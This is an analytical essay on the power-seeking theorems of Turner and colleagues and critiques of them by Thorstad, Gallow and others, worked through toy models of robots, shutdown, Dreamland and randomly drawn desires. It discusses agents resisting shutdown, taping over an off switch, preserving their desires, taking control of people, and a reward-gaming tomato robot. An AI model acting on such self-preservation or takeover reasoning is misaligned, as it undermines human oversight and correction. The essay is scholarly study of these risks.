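Early in their paper, Turner and colleagues state that their theorems apply to stochastic environments. Near the end, they add that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. Both statements are correct, because the proofs don't require deterministic transitions, but one set of options contains a copy of another only if the copy's probabilities match the original's exactly.

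The theorems also apply to some stochastic environments. Suppose every move in the toy world fails one time in five and leaves the robot where it was. The robot can keep trying, so it is still certain to end up in the room it wants, and the delay doesn't change its long-run average reward. The four long-run outcomes are the same as before, so Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 still apply. Ofer had asked Turner for an example of a stochastic environment to which the paper's main claim applies, and this is one, though its randomness is mild.

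Randomness that the robot can't correct does more damage. Suppose the floor of the Hallway is slippery, so that the robot sometimes slides into one of the two rooms it didn't choose and has to stay there. With independent uniform rewards and a patient robot, the figures are:

| Chance of getting the chosen room | Draws for which shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 29% |
| 50% | 44% |
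| 33% | 50% |

The theorems apply only to the top row. In the other rows, Off is a certain outcome but no room is, so the Hallway contains no copy of Off.

In those rows, the claim about most reward functions is false, not just unproved. Take the orbit in which one state has reward 0 and the other six have reward 1, and suppose the robot reaches its chosen room 90% of the time. If Off has the 0, the Hallway is better. If one of the three rooms has it, Off is better, because it gives a certain reward of 1, while the Hallway gives an expected reward of 0.95 since the robot may slide into the bad room. Off is therefore better for three of these reward functions and the Hallway for one. The count would be the same if the robot slipped only once in a million attempts.

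Turner thought the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetries. He sketched an argument only for uniform rewards, and gave no proof. The table supports him, since a 10% chance of slipping raises the figure for shutdown by only about four points. Ofer is right that a tiny amount of noise can take an environment outside the theorems, but this need not make much difference to how often shutdown is best, as Turner held. Turner's defence, however, relies on a particular distribution of rewards, which the orbits were supposed to make unnecessary.

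The theorems' conclusion can also hold where the theorems don't apply. One of Ofer's examples is an action that kills the agent with probability 0.7515746, when none of the alternatives involves that probability. Suppose the Dock shuts the robot down with that probability and otherwise leaves it in permanent standby. No option in the Hallway matches this gamble, but we can swap the reward of Off with that of the Lab, and the reward of Standby with that of the Library. In the Hallway, the robot can then choose freely between the two rewards it had to gamble on at the Dock, and a free choice is never worse than a gamble. The counting argument therefore still works, and the Hallway tends to be better in the long run.

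Ofer's Pac-Man example is harder to repair. If one ghost moves at random and the final screen shows where the ghosts are, a player who stays alive can't be sure of reaching any particular final screen. Corollary 6.14 requires at least two lasting states that the agent could be certain of reaching, so it doesn't apply. The paper's result about Pac-Man therefore depends on predictable ghosts. A living player still has plenty of influence over how the game ends, and avoiding the ghost may well be best for most ordinary distributions of rewards, but the corollary doesn't show that it is.

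### Cycles and reversible actions

The coffee robot can move freely between the Desk, the Corridor and the Kitchen, so its world has many cycles and reversible actions. It can also stay forever at the Desk, in the Kitchen or Off, which is all that Corollary 6.14 requires. A coffee robot that maximises average reward therefore tends not to end up Off. With independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best for 7 in 24 reward draws, or about 29%. Ofer's remarks about cycles and reversible actions are too sweeping here.

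Even Proposition 6.9, which holds at every discount rate, can apply when an action is reversible. If the toy robot can walk back from the Hallway to Start, the proposition still favours the Hallway over the Dock, provided that these are the only two exits from Start. If we add a third exit to a Yard, the robot can reach the Yard either directly or by going into the Hallway and coming back. The part of the proposition about optimal actions excludes this kind of overlap, so that part no longer applies.

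In the thread, Turner gave a rule of thumb for average reward and agreed that the paper should have explained it better. The rule uses lists of the long-run outcomes available after each of two actions. If the lists don't overlap and one contains a copy of the other, the action with the longer list tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. Turner and colleagues compare this to a fork in the road, and think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Turner said he had concentrated on survival because it meets these conditions automatically, since a dead agent can't reach any of the outcomes open to a living one.

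Ofer's complaint holds for choices between actions the agent can undo. From the Corridor, the coffee robot can go to the Desk or to the Kitchen, and every long-run outcome remains available either way, so the average-reward results don't favour either direction.

POWER hardly distinguishes them either. By Proposition 5.5, one reversible step changes POWER by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because an agent in the worse state can step into the better one. The bound adds up along a path, so states ten such steps apart differ by at most 0.1. For any fixed number of steps, the difference approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

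POWER fits poorly with the everyday idea of resources. Suppose a robot can pick up a toolbox and put it down again. Most people would say it has more power when holding the tools, but its POWER is almost the same either way. The toolbox makes a large difference only if the robot might lose it for good. The formalism therefore suits the worry that machines will resist shutdown much better than the worry that they will steadily accumulate money, which an agent can lose and earn again.

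Turner and Ofer also argued about the robot in a room with a vase. Ofer observed that swapping "intact" and "broken" everywhere turns any reward function that favours an intact vase into one that favours a broken vase, so on his view there is no tendency to spare the vase. Turner replied that he had meant only that most agents won't break it *immediately*, and that both points were correct.

A two-step version bears this out. The robot can break the vase on its first move or on its second, and after that nothing changes. Each condition of the vase at each step has its own independently drawn reward. For half of the draws, a patient robot does best by ending with the vase broken. But in half of those cases, it gets more reward if the vase is intact for the first step, so it waits until its second move to break it. The robot therefore leaves the vase alone on its first move in three draws out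 of four. It eventually breaks the vase in half of all draws, which matters more to anyone who cares about the vase.

### When power is out of the way

All these examples concern optimal agents, which don't always go where they would have the most POWER. Turner corrected his earlier claims on this point in a 2019 post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. In the post's example, you can go to college and then choose one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. You can also go to college after trade school, so trade school leaves all three careers open.

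If career rewards are drawn uniformly and you are patient enough, trade school has POWER 3/4 and college has POWER 2/3. But if only careers carry reward, you should go straight to college unless the third career is the best one, which happens one time in three. The fork in Appendix B of the 2021 paper, where seeking POWER is a detour for most goals, has the same numbers. Turner and colleagues explain the mismatch by comparing POWER to a mean and the probability of being optimal to a median. The third career raises the average payoff even though it isn't the best one for most people.

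Ofer gave Turner another example, in which an agent can stay where it is forever, or leave for good and choose among four other lasting states. In the long run, staying keeps five outcomes open and leaving keeps only four, so an agent that always sought POWER would never move. With independent rewards, however, leaving is optimal for four out of five reward draws. Turner replied that Theorem 6.13 predicts this correctly, since leaving allows four outcomes and staying forever is only one. He was right about the theorem, but the example also shows that "Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power" is true as a title in only some of the environments where the theorem applies.

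The 2019 post also withdrew Turner's interpretation of an earlier theorem, which related how much a group of possible futures contributes to POWER to how likely those futures are to be optimal. Rohin Shah, who later became a co-author of the paper, and Vanessa Kosoy had pointed out a problem with the interpretation, and Turner conceded that the relation was "a bit tautological". In the toy world, for example, the Hallway's POWER of 3/4 is the sum of three contributions of 1/4, one for each room. Each contribution is the probability that the room is best (1/3) times its average reward when it is best (3/4), so calculating the contribution already requires the probability we hoped to learn from it.

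Turner did not know of any mistake in the proofs, but he gave up hope of proving that agents seek out the states with the most power regardless of where they start, since the best course depends on the starting point. This fits the objection that effort matters, because a powerful position can be too far out of the way to be worth reaching.

### How patient the agent has to be

Theorem 6.13 covers many more environments than Proposition 6.9 because average reward does not depend on how many steps it takes to reach a state. Suppose we lengthen the Hallway so that the robot needs 69 more steps to reach a room than to reach Off, and only the four final states carry any reward. At γ = 0.99, discounting over those extra steps halves the value of a room.

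Shutdown is now best for 62.5% of draws with uniform rewards, compared with 25% under average reward. A robot with γ = 0.99 would behave almost exactly as the theorem predicts in the original toy world, but in the longer building it usually switches itself off. No single value of γ is close enough to 1 for every environment, because an agent must be much more patient when some options are distant than when everything is nearby.

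### The missing humans

The environments so far contain one agent. A Markov decision process can include people, but only as part of the rule that determines the next state, like the weather. They can't bargain with the agent, or guess its plans and change their own in response, unless someone writes that behaviour into the transitions. The results also don't measure what happens to anyone else's power.

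Turner and colleagues conjecture that, for discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others. They cite earlier experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became an adversary, while one that maximised it was helpful. Those agents had a person's power built into their objective, so we can't infer from the experiments what an agent with some other goal would do to people.

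Thorstad calls the resulting gap "premise shifting". The argument for existential risk depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He thinks the theorems instead support the premise that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist attempts to switch it off. That would help explain why we couldn't stop such an agent, but not why it had those goals.

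He considers two ways to close the gap. The first is to argue that an agent will take resources to keep its options open. Drawing on Gallow, he replies that disempowering people might remove options by leaving fewer agents to interact with, and that a preference for keeping options open need not be strong enough to cause a catastrophe. The second is to point out that agents that seek POWER seek power by definition. But POWER is only the ability to achieve one's own goals, whatever they are, and an agent could want it to benefit humanity or save the whales.

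The best reply questions where Thorstad puts shutdown avoidance in the argument. In the right environments, the theorems cover agents with many ordinary goals, not only catastrophic ones, and those agents also tend to avoid shutdown. If people control the off switch, an ordinary goal can therefore bring an agent into conflict with them, as it did for the coffee robot that taped over its switch. Thorstad grants that the argument would succeed if agents regarded the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. So the disagreement is partly about how much control over people an agent needs to prevent shutdown, and taping over a switch takes far less than disempowering humanity.

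We can put Gallow's point about options into the model as well. Suppose people and a robot share a building with three rooms.

- If the robot locks the people out, it can settle in any of the three rooms, which gives it three final states.
- If it shares, it can have only the Lab or the Library. When the people have nothing to offer, this gives it two final states, and locking them out tends to be optimal.
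- But suppose the people will build furniture or play music, whichever the robot requests. Sharing then gives it four final states, and sharing tends to be optimal.
- If the robot could take over all three rooms *and* make the people work for it, it would have six final states.

A defender of the conjecture should answer with the last case. Gallow's argument counts against getting rid of people, but much less against controlling them. Under average reward, when rewards are drawn independently, a choice that keeps six final states reachable beats one that keeps four in 60% of draws.

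That figure assumes that the takeover is certain to succeed. With uniform rewards and a one-in-ten chance that the takeover fails and the people switch the robot off for good, the figure falls to about 50%. It falls much further when both sides have more options. With 600 final states against 400, a certain takeover is better for 60% of reward draws, but a takeover with the same one-in-ten risk is better for fewer than 2%. A robot that can already choose the best of 400 outcomes has very little to gain from 200 more, and it would lose almost everything if it ended up Off. Even under average reward, which ignores any finite loss from a fight, a real chance of losing can make sharing the better policy for nearly every goal. The conjecture about resources therefore depends heavily on how likely an AI system would be to win, and the theorems take its strength relative to ours as given.

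## What "most reward functions" implies about one agent

Suppose an environment meets all of the theorems' conditions. In the toy world, the Dock leads to one final state and the Hallway leads to three, so a patient robot does better in the Hallway for most reward functions. "Most" here refers to the ways of rearranging a reward function, but a particular robot placed at Start has just one reward function, and the Dock may be best under that one.

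To get from the count to the robot, we need an argument like this:

1. Staying on gives the robot a set of long-run outcomes that contains a copy of the shutdown outcome, with others left over.
2. Therefore, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour staying on as favour shutdown.
3. The robot's reward function is as likely to be any member of its orbit as any other.
4. Therefore, the robot's reward function is at least as likely to favour staying on as to favour shutdown.
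5. The robot will do whatever its reward function makes optimal.
6. Therefore, leaving ties aside, the robot is at least as likely to stay on as to shut down.

Even this conclusion is weaker than "the robot will probably stay on", which needs a larger majority than the 2021 theorems guarantee. Premise 3, which we can call the symmetry premise, turns a count into a probability. It is easy to overlook because "most goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown" already sounds like a statement about probability.

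The symmetry premise doesn't have to hold exactly. The proof pairs each reward function that favours the Dock with a swapped partner that favours the Hallway, and it is enough for the partner to be at least as likely as the original. Anyone who makes the inference has to believe, for example, that people are at least as likely to build a robot that likes the Lab best as the matching robot that likes Off best.

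Turner and colleagues don't claim this. In a footnote to their voting analogy, they allow that some members of an orbit may be "more empirically likely to be specified" than others. In their discussion section, they say that without prior information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power, but that we do have such information, because "AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function". They then argue that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to specify. That may be true, but it is a claim about designers, which the proofs don't address.

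They also stress that the results apply to a single, fully known reward function. This is correct but less useful than it sounds, because if we know the robot's reward function, we can work out its best policy directly, without considering what it would do with other reward functions.

### An agent that prefers shutdown

Thorstad makes the point with an eight-state example from the 2021 paper. The agent can shut down, enter a room on the left, or enter a room on the right, and it can't leave a room once it has entered.

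| State | What the agent can do there | Value to Thorstad's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Start | shut down, go left or go right | 0 |
| Off | nothing: it remains Off | 3 |
| Left entrance | walk on to either spot in the left room | 0 |
| Left room, upper spot | only go to the lower spot | 2 |
| Left room, lower spot | stay, or go to the upper spot | 2 |
| Right entrance | walk on to either spot in the right room | 0 |
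| Right room, upper and lower spots | stay, or go to the other spot | 1 each |

This agent shuts itself down, since 3 is more than it can get anywhere else. The orbit of its reward function contains 8!/(2! × 2! × 3!) = 1,680 different reward functions, because two of the values occur twice and one occurs three times. To see which long-run behaviour is best under the others, we can sort them by the value they assign to Off. The alternatives to shutdown are staying at the lower left spot, alternating between the two left spots, and staying at either of the right spots.

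| Value at Off | Reward functions | Shutdown strictly best | Shutdown tied for best | Something else better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 210 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 420 | 108 | 122 | 190 |
| 1 | 420 | 3 | 27 | 390 |
| 0 | 630 | 0 | 0 | 630 |
| Total | 1,680 | 321 | 149 | 1,210 |

Shutdown is strictly best for 321 of the 1,680 reward functions in this orbit, or about 19%, and another option is strictly better for 72%. If we knew only that the agent's reward function came from this orbit, and gave every member equal weight, we should put the odds that the agent stays on at nearly four to one.

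The odds change quickly if the weights are unequal. Suppose a designer wants an agent that will accept shutdown, and is skilled enough to make each of the 321 reward functions ten times as likely as each of the others. Shutdown is then strictly best with a probability of 70%, or 96% if the factor is a hundred. The theorem remains true in both cases because it doesn't involve the weights.

Thorstad makes one mistake in setting up the example. He says the comparison with shutdown holds at every discount rate, but Turner and colleagues claim it only for long-run average reward. The stronger claim is false. A counterexample is the orbit in which one state has reward 0 and the other seven have reward 1, with a discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. If the 0 is at Off, going left is optimal and shutting down is not. If it is at the left entrance or the lower left spot, shutting down is optimal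 and going left is not, because the agent can't avoid the 0 on the left. Both are optimal in the other five cases, so the orbit favors shutting down over going left by two cases to one. The mistake doesn't affect Thorstad's objection, which applies just as well to average reward.

### How easily the agent could have had other values

Thorstad calls talk of rearranged values "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has. The worry can therefore only be about other agents that we might easily have built instead. He suggests a defender should argue that the agent prefers shutdown only by luck, since a slightly different design or training environment could have given it any rearrangement of its values. Most of those rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown, so on this argument, if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid it.

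Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He can help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who mildly enjoys robbery and thinks helping old ladies is terrible. Such people may exist, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have been one of them, even with different parents and a different upbringing. The way he learned his values tends to produce the original values rather than the swapped ones.

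Having more crimes to choose from doesn't make anyone more likely to be a criminal, but it does increase the share of arrangements that put a crime on top. If he could also blackmail or murder her, at −150 and −500, 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values would put a crime on top. With 99 possible crimes, 99% would. This matters because defenders of the theorems expect larger environments to produce larger majorities. A larger majority makes the conclusion more probable only if the process that gives the agent its goal depends in some way on the number of alternatives.

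Thorstad seems right that the count can't establish how easily an agent could have had other values. His story is less convincing as evidence about what an AI system's values will be, because we have much more experience of whether people rob old ladies than of what very capable machines value. His example also contrasts a kindness with a crime, while many of the swaps in the theorems are morally innocent, such as swapping a robot's preference for Off with one for the Lab. Most customers would want the robot that prefers the Lab, since one that liked Off best would shut itself down. Commercial pressure might therefore make goals that favour shutdown less likely than their share of the orbit. The symmetry premise can fail in either direction, and to know which, we have to look at what designers want and how well they get it.

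In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a longer treatment of the same subject, Thorstad (2024) criticises the theorems for "designer neutrality", meaning that they assume nothing about the designers. We want to know what is likely to happen given the choices that human designers will make, but the theorems describe what might happen if nobody exercised any judgment. They therefore show at most that someone should exercise judgment. Choosing a good reward function may be very difficult, but Thorstad insists that this needs a separate argument.

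Turner has suggested a more modest use of the orbits, which is to show that no set of reward values is so benign that mixing up which state gets which value wouldn't matter much. The theorems establish this in the environments they cover, because every orbit with a shutdown-favouring member also has one that favours staying on. This conclusion is fair and doesn't need the symmetry premise, but it is alarming only if real design mistakes resemble swaps, and the familiar ones mostly don't. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes and was rewarded for having few dry ones in view. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The designers' mistake was to reward what the agent could see, a poor substitute for what they wanted, rather than to swap the rewards of two states.

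### Dreamland

In his other main example, Thorstad accepts the counting and considers what follows from it. He replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

We can add Dreamland to the toy world by having the Dock lead to nine dream states instead of Off, and letting the robot stay in any of them indefinitely. The Hallway still leads to the Lab, the Library and the Garden. The Dock's options now contain a copy of the Hallway's, so Proposition 6.9 applies with the two exits reversed, and the robot should go to the Dock for most reward functions, at every discount rate. With independent rewards and a patient robot, Dreamland is best for 75% of draws, whereas shutdown was best for 25%.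 By the same reasoning that led us to expect resistance to shutdown, we should expect most robots to go to Dreamland and stay there.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept the result, the danger they identified is easy to remedy, because we can tell our agents about Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would value the dream states alike because they are so similar, they give up the way of counting that led to their original conclusion. An agent that treats nine dream states as one might do the same with the many ways of staying on.

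A defender can say more against the easy remedy than Thorstad allows. Most robots that would enter Dreamland on request would also enter it uninvited, before doing any work, so the designers would have to block access. If they allowed in only the robots that misbehave, they would give most robots a reason to misbehave. In the model, nobody ever interrupts the dreaming, but a real machine that counts sheep runs on a computer that somebody can unplug. If the machine cares enough about counting sheep, it has the usual reason to protect the computer first.

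So Dreamland might not be an easy replacement for an off switch. But defending the theorems on these grounds means accepting that three robots in four would prefer counting sheep to anything else, merely because we divided sheep-counting into nine states. Hardly anyone would believe that of a real robot. Turner's claim elsewhere that the task and the agent's implementation determine the correct model doesn't help. The nine dream states can be real and distinct, as nine different computations are, and an agent may still not care which of them it is in.

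A more promising defense is to agree that the dream states are alike and count something other than states. This gives up the 2021 paper's unrestricted counting, but the original conclusion still follows if the defender can explain why the nine dream states should count as one and the three rooms as three.

### Counting features instead of states

Turner has worked on such an explanation. He came to think that the original argument relies on an unrealistic set of goals. People normally reward an agent for things they can observe, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or a touchdown in football. Most rearrangements of these rewards would give one state a high value and a nearly identical state a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference, and nobody would write down such a goal. Turner therefore considered reward functions that depend only on certain *features* of a state. The reward of a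 state is the weighted sum of its features, and we rearrange the weights instead of the rewards.

In his first example, an agent in the middle of a small grid can go left, where there are two final states, or right, where there are three. Based on the number of states, his theorem guarantees only that going right is at least as good for half of each orbit. But suppose the reward depends only on the shape marked on the floor. Going left leads to a triangle, while going right lets the agent choose between a circle and a star. Restricting the goals this way strengthens the tendency, since going right is then at least as good for at least two-thirds of the arrangements of the weights.

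The same method works for Dreamland if we choose suitable features. In the table below, each weight or reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, and the robot is patient.

| What the robot's reward can depend on | Final options that count separately | Draws for which the Dock is best |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state, with a single Off state | Off and three rooms | 25% |
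| The exact state, with nine dream states | nine dreams and three rooms | 75% |
| The activity, with nine dream states | counting sheep, experimenting, reading, gardening | 25% |
| Whether the robot is dreaming | dreaming and not dreaming | 50% |

If the reward depends on the activity, the number of dream states makes no difference, and the figure is 25% again. But the last row is also a choice of features, and it removes the tendency entirely. Turner gives an equivalent example, in which the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, and as many goals favour death as favour life. The defender therefore needs a reason to think that the robot's goal will distinguish between experimenting and reading but not between one dream and another. People have more use for robots that distinguish between experimenting and reading, and that may well be a good reason, but it comes from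 what we know about people and robots, not from the symmetries of the environment.

Some choices of features don't allow the swap. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of the agent's two map coordinates. Going left lets the agent reach the points (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right lets it reach (1, 0) and (1, 1). Relabelling the coordinates can't turn the left-hand points into the right-hand ones, because it can't make negative numbers positive. An agent with two negative weights goes left however we rearrange the weights. Turner's condition for the method to work is that swapping two states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them.

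Negative weights matter in more realistic settings too. Turner considers a version of the strategy game StarCraft II in which the reward is a weighted sum of the resources an agent holds when the game ends. If any weight is positive, a successfully trained agent gathers that resource. If all the weights are negative, it discards what it has, gathers nothing and has no incentive to avoid losing. Rearranging negative weights leaves them all negative, so no reward function in that orbit encourages accumulation. A commenter objected that if the players started with large stocks, an agent penalized for holding resources might still have reason to cripple its opponent first, so that it could discard its own without interference. Turner agreed that other games could work differently.

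Whether such agents seek power therefore depends on which weights a designer might plausibly choose. Few designers would penalise every resource, so this exception probably doesn't matter much in practice. But we infer that from what designers want rather than from the theory. Turner remarked that his analysis of the game hadn't really revealed anything we couldn't have worked out without the theory.

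His general condition is that for every plausible goal that favours the smaller set of options, the swapped goal must also be plausible. This is an improvement because it replaces an assumption about all conceivable reward functions with one about plausible ones. But it doesn't make the swapped goal equally *likely*. Somebody might be able to write down both goals, even if one is a thousand times more common than the other.

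### Ignorance of the agent's goal

Someone might defend the symmetry premise as a description of our own uncertainty rather than a claim about how agents get their goals. On this view, if we know nothing about a robot's goal, we have no reason to think it values the Lab more than Off, or the reverse. We should therefore give the two possibilities equal probability, and do the same for every other pair of states.

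The theorems' comparisons hold for a person whose beliefs treat all the states alike, as they do for independent and identically distributed rewards. Relabeling the states leaves such beliefs unchanged, so their orbit has only one member. The person needn't assume independence and may think that rewards tend to be high together or low together, as long as no particular state gets special treatment. For anyone who really is this ignorant, steps 1 to 4 of the argument are sound.

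Ignorance of the robot's goal supports the symmetry premise only together with a view about which differences goals are likely to depend on. Someone who treats the four final states alike, counting Off as one of them, gives shutdown a probability of 25%. Someone who treats "on" and "off" alike gives it 50%. Someone who divides Off into nine states with different dreams, and treats all the final states alike, gives it 75%. All three can claim to be impartial, because not knowing the goal doesn't settle which alternatives to treat alike.

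In practice, we also know that somebody built the robot for a purpose and probably tested it, and we can often watch it work. The more we know, the less reason we have to give every member of the orbit the same weight, and the more the answer depends on how training shapes an agent's goals.

Turner tried to show that the conclusion still holds under at least one kind of unequal weighting, which makes simpler goals more probable. A goal's complexity is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, and each extra bit halves its probability. If a reward function favours shutdown, we can describe its swapped partner with the same program plus instructions for the swap. If those instructions take *k* bits, the partner has at least 1/2ᵏ of the original's probability. Summed over all the goals that favour shutdown, this means the total probability of goals that favour staying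 on is at least 1/2ᵏ of the total for goals that favour shutdown. It therefore can't be zero, however strongly we prefer simple goals.

However, *k* may be large, because the instructions have to pick out a suitable swap in a particular environment. With 10 extra bits, goals favouring staying on are guaranteed at least about a thousandth of the probability of goals favouring shutdown. With 100 bits, the guaranteed fraction is less than one in 10³⁰. Turner expected the true fraction to be far higher, since there are usually many suitable swaps and many simple goals that already favour staying on. That seems likely, but he proved only the bound, which is compatible with near certainty that the robot will shut itself down.

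## Results about power derived without reinforcement learning

The 2021 theorems are about agents that maximise reward in a Markov decision process. Several writers have instead used decision theory, the study of what an agent should choose given its goals and beliefs, however it acquired them. Their results also cover goals that can't be expressed as a sum of rewards.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an early formal model in which the world is divided into separate regions. At each step, the agent allocates its resources among the regions, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gets in return. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent in this model will pursue resources even when these have no direct bearing on its goal. *Walkthrough of 'Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals'* gives the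 example of an agent that wants only to prove the Riemann hypothesis and therefore wants a great deal of computing material. The agent has a reason to strip a region if it contains nothing the agent cares about and stripping it yields more resources than it uses up.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) objects that such a specific model gives only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. The rules for the regions determine in advance how much an agent gains by taking resources, and much of the real-world disagreement is about how large that gain is.

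### Desires chosen at random

Gallow assumes much less about the environment. He represents an agent's desires by giving every possible *world* a number, where a world is a complete history from the beginning of time to the end. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by how likely the act makes each world. Since we are supposed to know nothing about what the agent wants, Gallow treats its desires as a random draw that meets three conditions:

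1. Every world has the same expected value, μ, so we don't expect the agent to like any one world better than another.
2. Each world's value is symmetric around μ. It is as likely to be at least 5 points above μ as at least 5 points below.
3. The values are independent. Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

Gallow's first two propositions don't need these conditions, because they concern only which desires are possible. Proposition 1 is that if two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each over the other. Proposition 2 is that for any available act, infinitely many desires make it better than every alternative, but this holds only in what he calls a grand world decision, where the description of a world includes the act the agent chose.

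Suppose an agent can pick one of three prizes or accept one at random. If it cares only about which prize it gets, the random draw can't be better than all three prizes, because an average is never higher than the highest value in it. But if it also cares how it gets the prize, it may prefer the random draw because it enjoys surprises. Gallow thinks real decisions are of this second kind. A machine that is calculating digits of π might not want to interrupt its work to repurpose our atoms, and we shouldn't rule that out by assumption.

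Proposition 3 shows that, under the three conditions, the agent's desires are exactly as likely to favour one act as any other. Any set of desires can be inverted, so that each world is as far below μ as it was above it. If the original desires favoured one of two acts, the inverted desires favour the other, and the conditions make the two sets of desires equally likely. The result holds even when one act protects the agent's life and the other ends it.

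With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others to be best. Proposition 4 assumes that the values all come from the same normal distribution. Under that assumption, an act in a grand world decision is more likely to be best the less it leaves to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world given the act, adding the squares and taking the square root. An act with a certain result scores 1, and an even gamble between two worlds scores about 0.71.

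Suppose one act is sure to lead to one world, and two others are gambles, each with even odds between two worlds. The sure act is best in about 37% of random draws of the agent's desires, and each gamble is best in just under 32%. A gamble's value is an average over two worlds, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad. The sure act is therefore also the most likely to be the worst.

Under Proposition 5, each act in a grand world decision with n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. We can therefore never rule out an act just because it leaves a lot to chance.

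Gallow doubts that the bias against chance has much to do with the goals on Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may not know what it will choose afterwards, and the survival of a very disruptive agent may make the future harder to predict. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them would depend on how they responded. He also warns against assuming that a bias towards a choice makes that choice likely. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

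### Choices that come in stages

Instrumental convergence is mostly about improving one's position for later choices, so an analysis of one-off choices misses much of it. For choices made in stages, Gallow distinguishes two kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent chooses the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will choose later and picks its next step accordingly.

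His example of the difference involves an agent that wants only paperclips and a predictor that is never wrong. Yesterday the predictor gave the agent 100 paperclips if it foresaw that the agent would later hand one back. The predictor will now reveal its prediction unless the agent gives up 90 paperclips. Once the agent knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand one back. A sophisticated agent that treats its choices as evidence about the prediction will therefore give up 90 to avoid learning it, hand back one more and finish with 9. A resolute agent keeps the 90, hands back one as planned and finishes with 99.

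Resolute and sophisticated agents make the same choice in more ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent sees a different prize each day for ten days. It can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If the ten values are independent draws from the same distribution, the first prize has only a one in ten chance of being the best. A resolute agent waits because nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, while a sophisticated agent waits because it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. This is Gallow's bias towards choices that allow more choices later, and it closely resembles the 2021 result about keeping options open.

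Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so Gallow concludes that a resolute agent with normally distributed desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. If the agent can play at most twice, playing is the better first move in about 64% of random draws of its desires.

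Gallow adds that a sophisticated agent would take the safe option more often than a resolute one. This seems mistaken, since the best plan at the start of this game remains the best after each round, so both agents should make the same choices. The example also depends on counting "safe at once" and "safe after one round" as separate outcomes with unrelated values. An agent that cares only about whether it ends up alive will play only if it would rather be dead, which is true in half the draws.

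The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but can first change its desires so that it will definitely choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it will get whichever option it now prefers. Even if the agent also cares about whether its desires change, keeping them offers the better of two random values, while changing them offers only one. When all three values come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time.

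Not every agent will preserve its desires, since one whose only goal is to press a certain button will press it even if doing so changes its goals. But Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, and allows that it may make an agent unwilling to let us shut it down so that we can change its desires.

This bias depends on the agent being unable to control what it does after its desires change. If its commitments survived the change, it could change its desires and still carry out a plan to choose *b*. It would then have four possible plans, two of which keep its desires, and the figure would fall from two-thirds to one-half. So an agent that can commit to a whole plan may have less reason to preserve its desires, although it still tends to keep its later choices open.

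Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources in general. Each may give the agent more choices in a particular case but may also leave more to chance, and other people tend to create decisions for the agent as well as obstacles. He concludes that assessing the danger requires empirical work on what AI systems will actually want.

### Whether similar worlds should have similar values

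Readers of a draft that Gallow posted as *Instrumental Convergence?* raised two objections that turn out to be closely connected.

One commenter described a world in which an agent can make small changes at each of a million steps, or first improve its technology and gather resources so that its later changes have more effect. The commenter expected most agents with random desires to gain power this way first.

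Gallow replied that there may be more plans that start by seeking power, which would bias an agent towards them, but that their results may also be less predictable, which would bias an agent against them. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the commenter's example, but he was confident of Proposition 3, under which a resolute agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans.

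The commenter answered that Proposition 3 addresses the wrong question. One plan might make a million small changes to the world, while another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. The agent's desires are equally likely to favour either of these *particular* plans, but that doesn't tell us how likely the best plan of all is to begin by improving technology. The commenter thought that almost all the best plans could begin that way, even in a fully predictable world where the improvement adds no choices and neither of the two biases therefore applies.

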